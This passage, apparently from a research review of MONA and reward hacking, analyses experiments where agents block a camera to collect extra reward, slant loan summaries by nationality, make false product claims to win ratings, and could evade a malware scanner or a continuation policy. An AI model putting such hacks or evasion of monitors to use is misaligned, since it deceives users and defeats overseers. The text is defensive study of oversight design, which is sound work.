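Farquhar and colleagues call the early version of the hack "single-step" because only the summary has to change. It differs from the single-step hacks that MONA cannot stop, because a slanted summary brings no reward until somebody makes a decision. MONA does not credit the summary with that later reward, so it can prevent even the version that needs no coordination. The rollout undoes this by giving the decision reward at the first step.

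### Camera Dropbox

Farquhar and colleagues studied longer hacks in a grid world because language-model experiments with many steps were too expensive. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera points at the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes in.

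The intended reward subtracts 1 for every box after the first. The approval was the value function of the policy that is optimal for this reward. When that policy is k moves from finishing, the value is 1 − 0.01k.

Suppose that the direct route takes eight moves. After one move along it, seven remain, so the move earns −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92. A move towards the position from which the agent could block the camera might leave nine moves, and would then earn −0.01 + 0.91 = 0.90. A myopic agent takes the direct route because of this difference of 0.02. An agent that optimizes over the whole episode compares 0.92 with the full hack, which would earn 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 if it took 25 moves. (The route lengths are invented, but the rewards are those of the experiment.)

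Lindner told Filan (2025) that these values use the observed reward, which is given for every box, and not the intended reward. This policy gets the same reward under both because it never pushes in a second box. Doing so would lower its intended reward by 1 and avoid at most 0.5 in move penalties over a 50-move episode.

With exact approval, an agent that looked one step ahead behaved as intended. As Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the optimization horizon, the agent began to hack, first from starting positions where the hack took few steps and eventually from all of them. In a variant where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. The safe horizon depends on how many steps the agent needs to complete the hack, which developers will usually not know in advance.

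They also added random noise to the value function to imitate an overseer who makes mistakes. With a lot of noise, a one-step agent often failed the task, because errors can easily be larger than value differences as small as 0.02. A longer horizon compensated by letting the agent use more of the real reward. Even with that much noise, the agent was competent and didn't hack over a range of horizons. Lindner gave something like 5 to 15 steps as an example, and said he was surprised by how little the noise hurt.

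With approval set to zero everywhere, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' account of MONA, in which myopia provides safety and approval provides competence. It also suggests that bad approval can be worse than none, because random errors can favour a move that blocks the camera.

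Modeling human error as random noise is optimistic. Filan objected that people's mistakes have structure, and Lindner agreed that a systematic bias could be a bigger problem. Lindner expected even a random policy's value function to be fairly safe to use as approval, because such a policy would rarely find a subtle hack. An overseer who consistently approves of the early stages of a hack would be much more dangerous, but it is not known whether real overseers do this.

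### Why one continuation policy was safe

A value function averages over rollouts, so the approval in Camera Dropbox and the approval from the frozen decision model measure the same kind of quantity, apart from sampling noise. One was harmless and the other harmful because the continuation policy behaved differently in each case after the agent had set up the hack.

Let B be the extra reward that the hack brings, and let q be how much likelier the continuation policy is to collect it after the setup than after an honest step. Let c be whatever else the setup costs. The approval then changes by

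$$V^{\pi}(\text{after the setup}) - V^{\pi}(\text{after an honest step}) = qB - c$$

and a myopic agent learns the setup if this is positive and outweighs any difference in immediate reward.

In Camera Dropbox, q is zero because the well-behaved policy will not push in a second box, however the agent arranges the grid. Blocking the camera therefore has no value under that policy, which leaves only the penalty for the detour, 0.02 in the example.

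In the loan task, the frozen model earned a reward of about 0.2 with the neutral summaries, which means it was right about 60% of the time. If a slanted summary raised its accuracy to 80%, its reward, and so the approval, would rise to 0.6. The slant has little or no downside for the agent, so training reinforces it. For this to happen, the frozen model only has to react to tone, as most readers would, and doesn't need any intention to discriminate by nationality.

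Before using a rollout or a value function as approval, a developer should ask whether the continuation policy would complete the hack, and whether the agent could steer it into doing so. The second question is harder when the continuation policy is a language model or a person, because the developer can't look up what either will do in every state. Farquhar and colleagues expect the same failure if a human overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the resulting reward as approval. The agent could nudge the overseer towards finishing a hack without the overseer realizing it.

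Good behaviour by the continuation policy is not always enough either. In the running coding example, suppose that a frozen, honest programmer writes the code after the agent has written the tests. The programmer always tries to solve the whole problem, and the code passes 70% of the thorough tests and 95% of the trivial ones because trivial tests are easier to pass. If these pass rates are used as approval, they favour trivial tests by 0.25, which is more than enough to overturn the overseer's original preference of 0.1 for thorough tests. The agent's choice of trivial tests corrupts the measurement before the programmer writes any code. Camera Dropbox doesn't have this problem because blocking the camera yields no reward until somebody pushes in another box.

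Whether the agent learns a hack also depends on how many steps the hack takes. An appendix to the MONA paper proves that if the approval is the value function of some policy, the trained agent earns at least as much observed reward as that policy from every state. Farquhar and colleagues present this as an advantage over imitation, which can at best match the policy. In the loan task, however, the agent can produce the hack by changing a single step to improve on the frozen model's reward. In Camera Dropbox, the agent has to make several moves that look wasteful under the well-behaved policy before any of them increases its reward.

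This protection would disappear if developers kept replacing the continuation policy with the newly trained agent, perhaps to keep the approval up to date. Suppose the camera is already blocked, one box is in the hole and the other is one push away. A myopic agent would push it in, because that single move earns a reward of 1. If this agent becomes the next continuation policy, its value function assigns a higher value to reaching that position, and the next agent learns to get there. Each replacement carries the reward one step further back, until blocking the camera raises the agent's reward. This procedure is policy iteration, a standard algorithm that ends with an optimal policy for the observed reward.

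### Heath's learned approval

Real overseers won't have an exact value function for good behaviour, so Heath replaced the one in Camera Dropbox with a learned approximation. His approval model consists of two simple classifiers fitted to examples from sampled attempts. Given the time, state and action, one predicts the probability that the attempt shows the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it shows hacking. The reward is the first probability minus the second.

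Heath compared the best of these runs with the MONA team's released results for the same environment. The last row gives the remainder after the two kinds of behaviour listed above it.

| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Released results | Released results | Heath's own run |
| Training steps | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | 1,536 |
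| Hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Neither | 0.8% | 0.1% | 88.1% |

The 0% in the last column is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails to get even one box into the hole is unlikely to get two in. Heath makes this point too, and asks whether MONA constrained the agent or the approval was too weak to teach it anything. His runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps. If these are moves in the grid, as is usual for the library he used, 1,536 steps is about 30 full-length episodes. The comparison with million-step runs doesn't show whether an agent under ordinary training would have learned to hack in so few steps. Ordinary training for the same number of steps would be a more informative baseline.

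Most configurations also had only one random seed, and Heath warns that results can vary even when the seed is fixed. The classifiers were logistic models, which are far simpler than the language models that would judge a real agent. The contrast between 91.5% and 0% is much better supported, but it comes from the original team's results, so it is not an independent replication of the neural-network training. (Heath did rerun the simpler tabular version.)

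A longer run of the same design still wouldn't test the leak that matters most for learned approval. Heath's model learns from how attempts turn out, but someone has already labelled the hacks, and the reward subtracts the estimated probability of a hack. Suppose the classifiers give a direct move an 80% chance of intended behaviour and no chance of hacking, and give a camera-blocking move 10% and 60%. Heath's formula scores the direct move 0.8 and the blocking move 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. Suppose also that the observed reward is 1 for the intended behaviour and 2 for the hack. Ignoring the cost of moves, a model fitted to that reward would predict about 0.8 for the direct move and 0.1 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.3 for the blocking move, so a myopic agent trained on its predictions would learn from the same data to block the camera.

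To supply the hacking labels, someone must know the hack in advance. For hacks that the overseer cannot recognize, the observed reward may be the only outcome label. Heath leaves approval based on rollouts to future work, whether the rollouts follow the overseer's policy or the agent's own. The construction that failed in the loan task therefore seems untested in Camera Dropbox.

### How far the results carry

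The evidence that outcome-based approval can bring a hack back is stronger than the evidence that MONA is safe without it. One clear example is enough to show that a frozen continuation policy doesn't guarantee safety, and the loan experiment provides one, backed by a causal test. The experiment doesn't measure how often hacks would return in practice or how large the effect would be. The claim that MONA prevents hacking needs to hold across many tasks and for much stronger agents, and a few small environments can't establish that.

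MONA's result on the loan task could fail under stronger training. Filan pointed out that a summary might depend on nationality by accident, since almost any change in the input changes the output slightly. MONA would then reward the second step for using this clue, because doing so raises its immediate reward. Lindner thought this might happen with harder optimization or a more capable model, especially since nationality is a single bit in this task, which is easier to pass on by accident than a complicated message. The decision would then depend on nationality even though no outcome information had leaked into the approval for the summary.

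The task was also easy for MONA because the agent wrote useful summaries even though the first-step reward did not encourage them. It probably did so because the applications were short and it could repeat nearly everything relevant. Lindner would expect some loss of performance with long applications and a strict length limit. To prevent this, a developer could have a judge score whether the summary includes the relevant facts. The developer would then have to choose how to assess relevance, and might go back to checking which summaries led to correct decisions.

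The experiments can distinguish MONA from ordinary training only where ordinary training produces the hack. Farquhar and colleagues report another environment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected agents under ordinary training to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding their price limits in their opening bids, but then settled into the same competitive bidding as under MONA. The team attributes this to problems with the learning setup. Readers could easily mistake a null result like this for evidence that a leaky approval signal is safe.

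Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for much more realistic demonstrations, but that language-model agents at the time explored too poorly for training over many turns to work. He expected this to be easier by 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but there appears to be no published replication of the loan or frozen-model experiments with a stronger model.

The closest follow-up is *Do Models Say What They Learn*, a preliminary study that rebuilt the loan data for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The study labelled every Canadian applicant "approve" and every American applicant "reject", and rewarded the model for decisions that matched these labels. After about 150 training steps, roughly 99.5% of the model's decisions on 2,000 new applications followed nationality, yet its written reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. When the researchers changed the nationality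 in the prompt but kept the reasoning fixed, about 85% of the decisions stayed the same, so most of nationality's influence seems to have come through how the reasoning presented the applicant. This result, from a different model trained without a monitor, supports the finding that outcome rewards can teach a model to slant its intermediate text. The study had no myopic condition and no separate approval for the reasoning, so it didn't test whether MONA would have prevented the slant.

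## Studies of judges who know how things turned out

In the loan experiment, a fixed formula turned the result of the decision into the approval for the summary. But an overseer who happens to see a test report could still score the tests as they would have without it. If overseers could do this reliably, it wouldn't matter much what they saw. Psychologists have studied whether people can, mostly with medical decisions and gambles, and the evidence suggests that on average they can't.

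### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias makes a known outcome seem more probable than it looked beforehand. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, describe a 1975 experiment in which Fischhoff told some people how a scenario ended and asked them to guess what probability an uninformed group would give that ending. Their guesses were higher than the probabilities the uninformed group gave.

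Outcome bias occurs when a decision's result directly makes a judge rate the decision better or worse, even though the result carries no information about how well the person decided. A judge can show outcome bias while fully accepting that the odds were the same either way.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias could both affect approval in MONA. Hindsight bias distorts the overseer's forecast of how much a step will help. Once the overseer knows that the code passed every test, success seems to have been likely ever since the agent wrote the tests. Outcome bias can then further raise the score for writing them.

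Baron and Hershey point out that a result is fair evidence when the decision-maker knew things the judge doesn't, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead the judge about them. The overseer of a capable agent is often in this position. For example, code passing all its tests is some evidence that the tests contain no errors, so even a perfectly rational overseer would raise the score. This makes the score better for most purposes, but in MONA it is still a leak, even if the overseer was right to use the result.

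### Experiments with students

To measure outcome bias alone, experimenters have to give the judge everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey did this with 20 students and 15 medical cases. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version, and the man dies in the other. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), with a reminder to judge the quality of the thinking. Each student rated both versions, with other cases in between.

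Decisions with good results scored 0.70 points higher on average. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, lower in 9% and the same in the rest. Many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the design probably understates the effect.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the results into account. Seven said no, but their ratings still favoured the successes. Four of the eight said they had ignored the results, but all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

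These students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the case described. In another experiment, 40 students rated choices between gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, such as a certain $200 against an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the riskier choice scored about 10 points higher when it won than when it lost. When the person had turned down the riskier option, that decision scored about 5 points lower if the option would have won. Simulated results for actions the agent didn't take might therefore also bias an overseer who sees them.

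The effect was smaller in a medical experiment with 29 students, who were told explicitly that the physician had no further information and no influence over who operated. All said that results should not affect the rating. They still rated successes higher, but only by 2.9 points on the 60-point scale.

In the last experiment, Baron and Hershey gave their judges a reason to prefer the decision that turned out badly. They asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate had twice chosen a deck of cards for both of them, and that a red card won each of them $20. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mix of colours. In one condition, the classmate tried the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching made sense after a black card, but a red card was a reason to stay. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing.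 After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Few students mentioned that the first card was informative, so most had probably missed the argument. The experiment therefore suggests that people rely on the result when they can't see what was wrong with the decision. It doesn't show that they override a reason they have understood. An overseer who doesn't notice that trivial tests are preparation for a hack is in the same position as most of these students.

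Baron and Hershey suggest that knowing the result draws a judge's attention to particular arguments. A death on the operating table makes the 8% risk prominent, and it stays prominent when the judge tries to imagine not knowing the result. Their data support this explanation in only some conditions, so it accounts for only part of the bias. They conclude that understanding the difference between a good decision and a good result isn't enough to remove the bias.

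### A larger replication

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 online participants and registered their analysis in advance. Each participant saw one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, a gap of about 1.11 points on the original scale. The gap was 1.36 when the physician had made the decision and 0.86 when the patient had.

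This gap is larger than the original 0.70, perhaps partly because participants couldn't copy an earlier rating and had to answer a question about whether the operation had succeeded before giving their own. Most participants also thought the result *should* count. They rated its importance at about 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most of the gap doesn't come from people who tried to ignore the result and failed.

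The 44 participants who said that the result should not count are the best comparison for an overseer told to judge only the step. Their ratings were still 0.75 points higher after a success. The group is small and the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 1.08 standard deviations. Aiyer and colleagues asked about the result's importance only after participants had rated the decision, so some of the 44 may not have had the principle in mind at the time.

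In both studies, every group learned the outcome, so it is unclear whether good outcomes raise ratings or bad ones lower them. This doesn't matter for a myopic agent, because training depends on the difference between the scores of two actions.

### Experts and identical care

Professional reviewers show the effect too. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each reviewer saw only one version of a case, according to Cooper's account of a talk by Cheney in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*. The reviewers didn't know the study's purpose and rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or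 impossible to judge.

The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. These shifts are large for a comparison between two bad outcomes.

Some of it may be fair inference, though. A case summary can't include everything that happened in the operating room, so a reviewer might reasonably take a permanent injury as a sign that the care was worse than described. Caplan and colleagues also asked reviewers for their personal judgement of reasonable practice and gave them no detailed criteria. Cheney said in his talk that expert reviewers agree so little about the standard of care that the profession needs practice guidelines. Vague standards, such as "how promising is this step?", probably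 leave more room for the result to influence the rating.

### How large a bias changes the agent's choice

In the running example, the overseer prefers thorough tests by 0.1 and the pass rates differ by 0.3. As with bootstrapping, the agent's choice flips if the overseer's score rises by more than a third of a point per point of visible outcome. The human results give a rough idea of whether outcomes would sway real overseers that much. The table gives each effect as a share of its rating scale, so it can be read as a change in an approval score between 0 and 1.

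| Judges | Effect of the better result | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey: 20 students, medical cases | 0.70 of 6 points | 11.7% |
| Baron and Hershey: 40 students, gambles | 9.9 of 60 points | 16.5% |
| Baron and Hershey: 29 students who called results irrelevant | 2.9 of 60 points | 4.8% |
| Aiyer and colleagues: all 692 participants | 1.11 of 6 points | 18.5% |
| Aiyer and colleagues: 44 who said results should not count | 0.75 of 6 points | 12.5% |
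| Caplan and colleagues: 112 anesthesiologists | 28 to 31 percentage points | 28–31% |

None of these effects reaches one third. If the overseer sees exact pass rates and reacts in proportion to them, an effect of 12.5% gives trivial tests an advantage of 0.125 × 0.3, or about 0.04, so thorough tests still score higher. With an effect of 31%, they score higher by less than 0.01.

But the participants in most of these experiments learned only that something had succeeded or failed. Suppose the overseer also sees only "all tests passed" for trivial tests and "some tests failed" for thorough ones. The visible outcomes now differ by a full point instead of 0.3, so the threshold falls to 0.1. An effect of 12.5% raises the score for trivial tests from 0.5 to 0.625, above the 0.6 for thorough ones. Every effect in the table except the 4.8% would flip the choice, so a cruder report can distort the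 choice more than a precise one even though it contains less information.

The conversion is loose, because people may react more strongly to a patient's death than to a failed software test. On the other hand, the student and online experiments excluded hindsight bias and fair inference as far as possible, and both would affect a real overseer's ratings. Many individual ratings stayed the same when the result changed, but that doesn't remove the problem, because training averages over many ratings.

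### Evaluators who see simulated consequences

A drawback of withholding an action's results is that the judge has to predict them, and the agent can influence the prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this is a basic flaw in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common practice of training chatbots on people's ratings. A chatbot that gives overly optimistic advice gets a good rating at the end of the conversation, before the user acts on the advice and finds out it was wrong.

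They express the difference between the two kinds of feedback as

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^{H}}\big[EU(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^{W}}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

Here s stands for the facts, such as whether a television really has 8K resolution, and z for the user's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what they buy. EU is the expected benefit to the user. The foresight value averages over the user's beliefs about the facts, so the chatbot can raise it by lying. The hindsight value averages over the probabilities that a separate world model assigns to the facts. If the conversation isn't part of that model's input, a lie can't change those probabilities, and a lie that leads the user to make a bad purchase lowers the hindsight value.

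Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) simulates what the user does next and what results, then shows this to the evaluator before asking for feedback. In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer who is choosing between three products. The chatbot has a table of prices and features that the customer can't see. True utility is −1 if the customer buys something that lacks a required feature and 0 if they buy nothing. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, played the customer, the evaluator and the world model, and smaller Llama models were trained on its preferences between pairs of conversations.

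With immediate feedback, one of these smaller models reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the evaluator also learned whether the purchase met the customer's requirement, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. When the small model simulated the outcomes instead of the larger one, true utility was still 0.12.

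Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, people rated the misleading chatbot as highly as the honest one before they knew the result. This is a problem for MONA, which relies on the overseer preferring good behaviour at least slightly.

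They were poorly informed judges, however. Anyone who could see the product table could have spotted the false claims before the customer bought anything. Liang and colleagues compared hindsight with feedback from a customer who couldn't check the facts. They did not include an evaluator who saw the table but not the result, which would still be foresight approval. The experiment therefore shows that feedback from uninformed customers rewards lying, but not that only hindsight can prevent this.

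Evaluators with hindsight can also miss a better option that the customer didn't choose. In one example that Liang and colleagues present as a failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot recommended a $950 model as the only suitable option, although a $770 model also had them. The customer bought the $950 model, and the evaluator would have learned only that it had adjustable racks. Training on this feedback doesn't encourage a chatbot to mention the cheaper model.

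### Language-model evaluators

These results also show that a language-model evaluator responds to outcomes, since the two training conditions differed in what the evaluator saw and produced very different chatbots. But Liang and colleagues wanted the outcome to count, so this isn't evidence of bias. They also compared the evaluator with people in 10 scenarios, and its choice of shop matched the human majority's every time. This supports using it as a stand-in for customers, but the comparison didn't test how much its score for a fixed step would change if only the result changed, or whether an instruction to ignore the result would reduce that change.

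The human figures may overstate or understate the effect in a language model. The matching experiment is easier with a model than with people because a developer can give it the same tests twice, once with a report that everything passed and once with a report of failures, and it will have no memory of its first answer. The developer can then compare the average difference in score with the approval gap between the actions the agent is choosing from.

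### The reply from the MONA team

Farquhar and colleagues classify the behaviour that RLHS targets as single-step hacking. They object that hindsight feedback brings back multi-step hacks, and they cite their frozen-model experiment as a concrete example. For future superhuman models, they would rather keep foresight approval and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people evaluate work they couldn't judge unaided.

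In both the shop and the loan task, the agent writes a text, someone else reads it and makes a decision, and the agent's reward depends on the result. Rewarding the agent in hindsight makes it pursue whatever that result measures. Honest advice won in the shop because the result reflected what the customer wanted. The loan labels rewarded discrimination by nationality, so a useful text was one that passed the nationality on.

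In the shop, the chatbot also couldn't change the facts that determined the result, because nothing it wrote could raise a television's resolution. In the coding example, the agent writes the tests that produce the pass rate, so the world model's independence from the conversation gives no protection. A perfectly accurate simulation would predict that code written for trivial tests passes all of them.

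The same assumption appears in the theory behind RLHS. Liang and colleagues prove that a judge who sees N steps ahead misjudges the difference in total reward between two courses of action by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9 and rewards that vary by at most 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 with 20 steps of hindsight and about 0.05 with 50. More hindsight brings the judge closer to the truth if r is the user's real benefit, but if r is a flawed reward that the agent can exploit, it brings the judge closer to rewarding the complete hack. In Camera Dropbox, a longer optimization horizon had that effect.

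Neither group has tested the other's case. Liang and colleagues gave their chatbots no chance to carry out a multi-step hack, and they acknowledge that tasks with many stages may need a different form of simulation. Farquhar and colleagues had no judge in their frozen-model experiment who could have noticed the slant or discounted the result. They also haven't shown that foresight approval with scalable oversight would have stopped the false claims in the shop.

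The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend better monitoring first. For a chatbot that can't affect how anyone measures the result, the evidence favours hindsight over ratings from uninformed users. For an agent that can affect the measurement, the human studies suggest it is risky to show the overseer the result and rely on an instruction to ignore it. To compare the two approaches directly, researchers would need a task that allows both kinds of hack, such as one where a coding agent can either oversell its tests to the overseer or write trivial ones.

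## Which outcome information an overseer can be given

An overseer needs some knowledge of outcomes, because judging whether a step is promising takes experience of what has worked before. Developers therefore have to choose which results may influence approval.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce an approval score, ordered roughly from most to least safe by how much the score depends on what the agent achieves in its environment. They expect greater dependence to reduce safety and raise observed reward, though some of the increase may come from hacks.

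At the safe end, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves of a step if it would help them. In the running example, a human programmer would read the tests and ask whether they would help in writing the code. The agent gains nothing by preparing a trick that only it could carry out. However, it also earns no approval for starting a plan too ambitious for the overseer to carry out.

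A looser version allows the overseer to assume that the agent will carry on, and to predict how useful the step will be without seeing what the agent does next. This permits more strategies, because the overseer no longer has to be able to carry out the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect this version to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments.

The overseer can also delegate the prediction to a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out according to what happens. The agent can then earn approval for plans that only the predictor understands, but the overseer has to trust that the predictor is forecasting what the overseer cares about.

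The other three constructions use outcomes that somebody has produced. In the first, the overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and turns the resulting reward into approval. This discourages hacks that the overseer would almost never complete, but not those that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing, as with the frozen model in the loan task. In the second, the agent finishes the task in a simulator. A perfect simulator would give the agent the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning, so this protects only against hacks that exploit something the simulator leaves out. In the third and least safe, the overseer plays out the real episode, observes the final reward and repeats the calculation ordinary reinforcement learning would have done, which makes MONA pointless.

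Heath interprets this list as a conjecture that safety decreases steadily from one end to the other. Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture across the whole list, and existing experiments suggest that a construction's position on it doesn't determine whether the construction is safe. The frozen-model rollout and the value function in Camera Dropbox were the same kind of construction, but only the rollout brought the hack back.

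### The trouble with accurate predictors

Delegation is the hardest construction to classify, and the MONA team's statements about it conflict. Early in their paper and again in their post, Farquhar and colleagues list prediction markets among the legitimate ways to produce approval, as long as nobody uses the actual outcome of the agent's action. But later in the paper they warn that a market could bring back the hack in the loan task. Traders might notice that a summary's tone reveals the applicant's nationality, and so predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why the traders made that prediction.

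A reader of the post objected that people often can't interpret a market's prices. A member of the team agreed that, with a market, it is no longer accurate to say that individual humans understand the agent's strategy. David Lindner said in his interview with Filan that if people evaluate a future predicted by a perfect simulator or a prediction market, future reward leaks into the agent's current incentives.

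The conflict arises because an accurate forecast of a flawed reward has the same flaw. In the running example, a market that forecasts the pass rate perfectly would price thorough tests at 0.7 and trivial tests at 1.0. As with an exact critic, adding these values to the overseer's approval makes trivial tests score higher, even though nobody has observed this episode's outcome.

Less accurate markets are safer in this respect. Suppose the price is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by how much money each trader has. Naive traders expect the same pass rate from both kinds of tests, while informed traders know that the agent writes lazy code for trivial tests. The price gap is then 0.3 multiplied by the informed traders' share of the money, so it outweighs the overseer's preference of 0.1 once that share exceeds one third. The share is likely to grow because the market has to pay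 out on real results, so traders who foresee the hack win money from those who don't and gain more influence over the next price. The prices in a market that starts out harmless could therefore come to reflect the hack as a result of the agent's own episodes, even though each price is a forecast.

Filan described the general problem in terms of what the overseer knows. An overseer who doesn't know that a step leads to high reward won't favour it for that reason, and one who sees both the reward and the objectionable way of getting it won't approve the step. The danger arises when the overseer can tell that the result will look good but not that the path to it is bad. Lindner agreed, but thought this combination was unlikely when a person simply imagines what will happen. He accepted prediction markets as one case where it could occur.

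Filan suggested a case in which an agent might set up a company or a computer program to pursue some target, and an overseer might correctly expect it to succeed without being able to foresee how. An overseer who approves the setup is in effect approving in advance whatever meets the target. Lindner said that avoiding this was a key problem in designing approval and that the team had no general answer.

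Prediction markets can partly address this by changing what their contracts pay out on. A contract that pays out on the pass rate rewards traders for forecasting the hack. It would not do so if it paid out on whether an independent reviewer, given a week and only the tests, would call the tests thorough, because the agent's later code can't affect the review. The agent might still fool the reviewer, but only with the tests, in a single step.

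### Questions for sorting outcome information

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, and their proof suggests a way to sort outcome information. In it, they draw training as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. They use Everitt and colleagues' 2021 result that an agent has an incentive to control a quantity exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that quantity, to something the agent is rewarded for. Under MONA, the action affects its own reward and approval through the state it produces. Later states and rewards are not on any such path, because no arrow leads from them to the current step's reward or approval.

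Showing the overseer a later result adds an arrow. If the second step's reward influences the approval for the first, the diagram contains the path

$$a_1 \to s_2 \to a_2 \to r_2 \to r^A_1$$

and the agent again has an incentive to choose its first action for the sake of the second reward. The diagram shows only that the incentive exists, and not how strong it is. Five questions help to establish whether a piece of information opens such a path, and how much harm the path could do.

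- Does the information come after the judged step? If not, the step can't have influenced it. The team makes an exception for the immediate result of an action. When an agent that is booking a restaurant table clicks the wrong link, the overseer may see the page that opens, which helps to avoid silly mistakes. Only one action has produced that page, so at worst the exception rewards a single-step hack.
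- Can the agent alter the measure? The agent writes the tests that determine the pass rate, but it can't change last year's sales figures.
- Who carries on after the step, and can the agent steer them? A continuation policy is dangerous if it might complete a hack, knowingly or not.
- How often do developers refit the approval model, and on whose episodes? A commenter on the post suggested that a trusted but weaker model could evaluate a stronger model's advice while learning from experience which advice works. A member of the team replied that a weaker model trained to solve the task would learn to accept whatever the stronger one advised, and so would no longer constrain it.
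- Can the overseer say why the step is good without mentioning the result? Another commenter proposed telling human raters to mark down any leap they can't follow, even a correct one, in favour of several smaller steps that each make sense.

The table applies these questions to eight kinds of information. "Tested" means a training experiment bears directly on the verdict, and "reasoned" means the verdict follows from the incentives or the algebra.

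| Information | What decides the verdict | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results from before the step | The step can't have affected them | Show | Reasoned |
| Test results from after the step | The agent can influence them, and results sway human judges | Withhold | Reasoned, with support from studies of human judges |
| Final states | They include the effects of later actions, and a hack can make them look good | Withhold | Reasoned |
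| Held-out scores | They come after the step, and the agent may find a way to affect them | Use for evaluation only | Reasoned |
| Outcomes of trusted people's past work | The agent had no part in them | Show, if the people couldn't inflate the measure | Reasoned |
| Outcomes of the agent's earlier versions | Each refit can carry a later reward one step further back | Withhold | Reasoned |
| Simulator runs | The continuation policy may complete the hack | Withhold, unless it would never do so and the agent can't steer it | Tested: one failure in the loan task, one success in Camera Dropbox |
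| Audits used only to halt training | No audit score enters the training signal | Use, but limit restarts | Reasoned |

Only the simulator verdict has direct experimental support, and the evidence for each half of it comes from a single environment. In Camera Dropbox, the team calculated the continuation policy's value exactly rather than simulating it. The other verdicts depend on how well the diagram describes a real training run.

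The first row assumes a horizon of one step. Suppose the agent writes tests, runs them and then writes a report. An overseer who judges the report can be shown the test results, because they came before it. Trivial tests could make the report look better and earn it more approval. With a longer horizon, that approval would reach the step in which the agent wrote the tests, but under one-step training none of it does.

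Trusted people's past work is the most useful outcome information because an overseer can learn from it what tends to succeed, but the developer still needs to choose the measure of success carefully. If a developer fitted an approval model to human programmers' projects and defined success as passing each project's own tests, the model would probably learn that easy tests predict success, even if every programmer was honest. The number of faults users reported in the following year would be a better measure. Approval models fitted to such data can also misjudge an agent's actions when no person in the data had tried them.

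The table includes audits because developers need a way to find out that training has gone wrong. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics. They imagine an agent rewarded for profit that discovers it can send ransomware. A simple scanner would probably catch the malicious code. But if developers penalized the agent for the scanner's alarms under ordinary reinforcement learning, it might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. An audit that only stops the run doesn't train the agent to evade the scanner.

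The audit can still select for agents that evade it if developers keep restarting training. If every run produces a hacking agent and the audit misses one in ten, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 independent runs passes. Developers should therefore record how many runs they discarded and make a substantive change to the training before trying again.

### Held-out scores in 2026

The held-out score looks like the best candidate for an exception to these rules. In the running example, the agent can't tamper with it. The score is 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.4 for trivial ones, so adding it to the first-step approval would reinforce the overseer's preference for thorough tests, with totals of 1.4 and 0.9.

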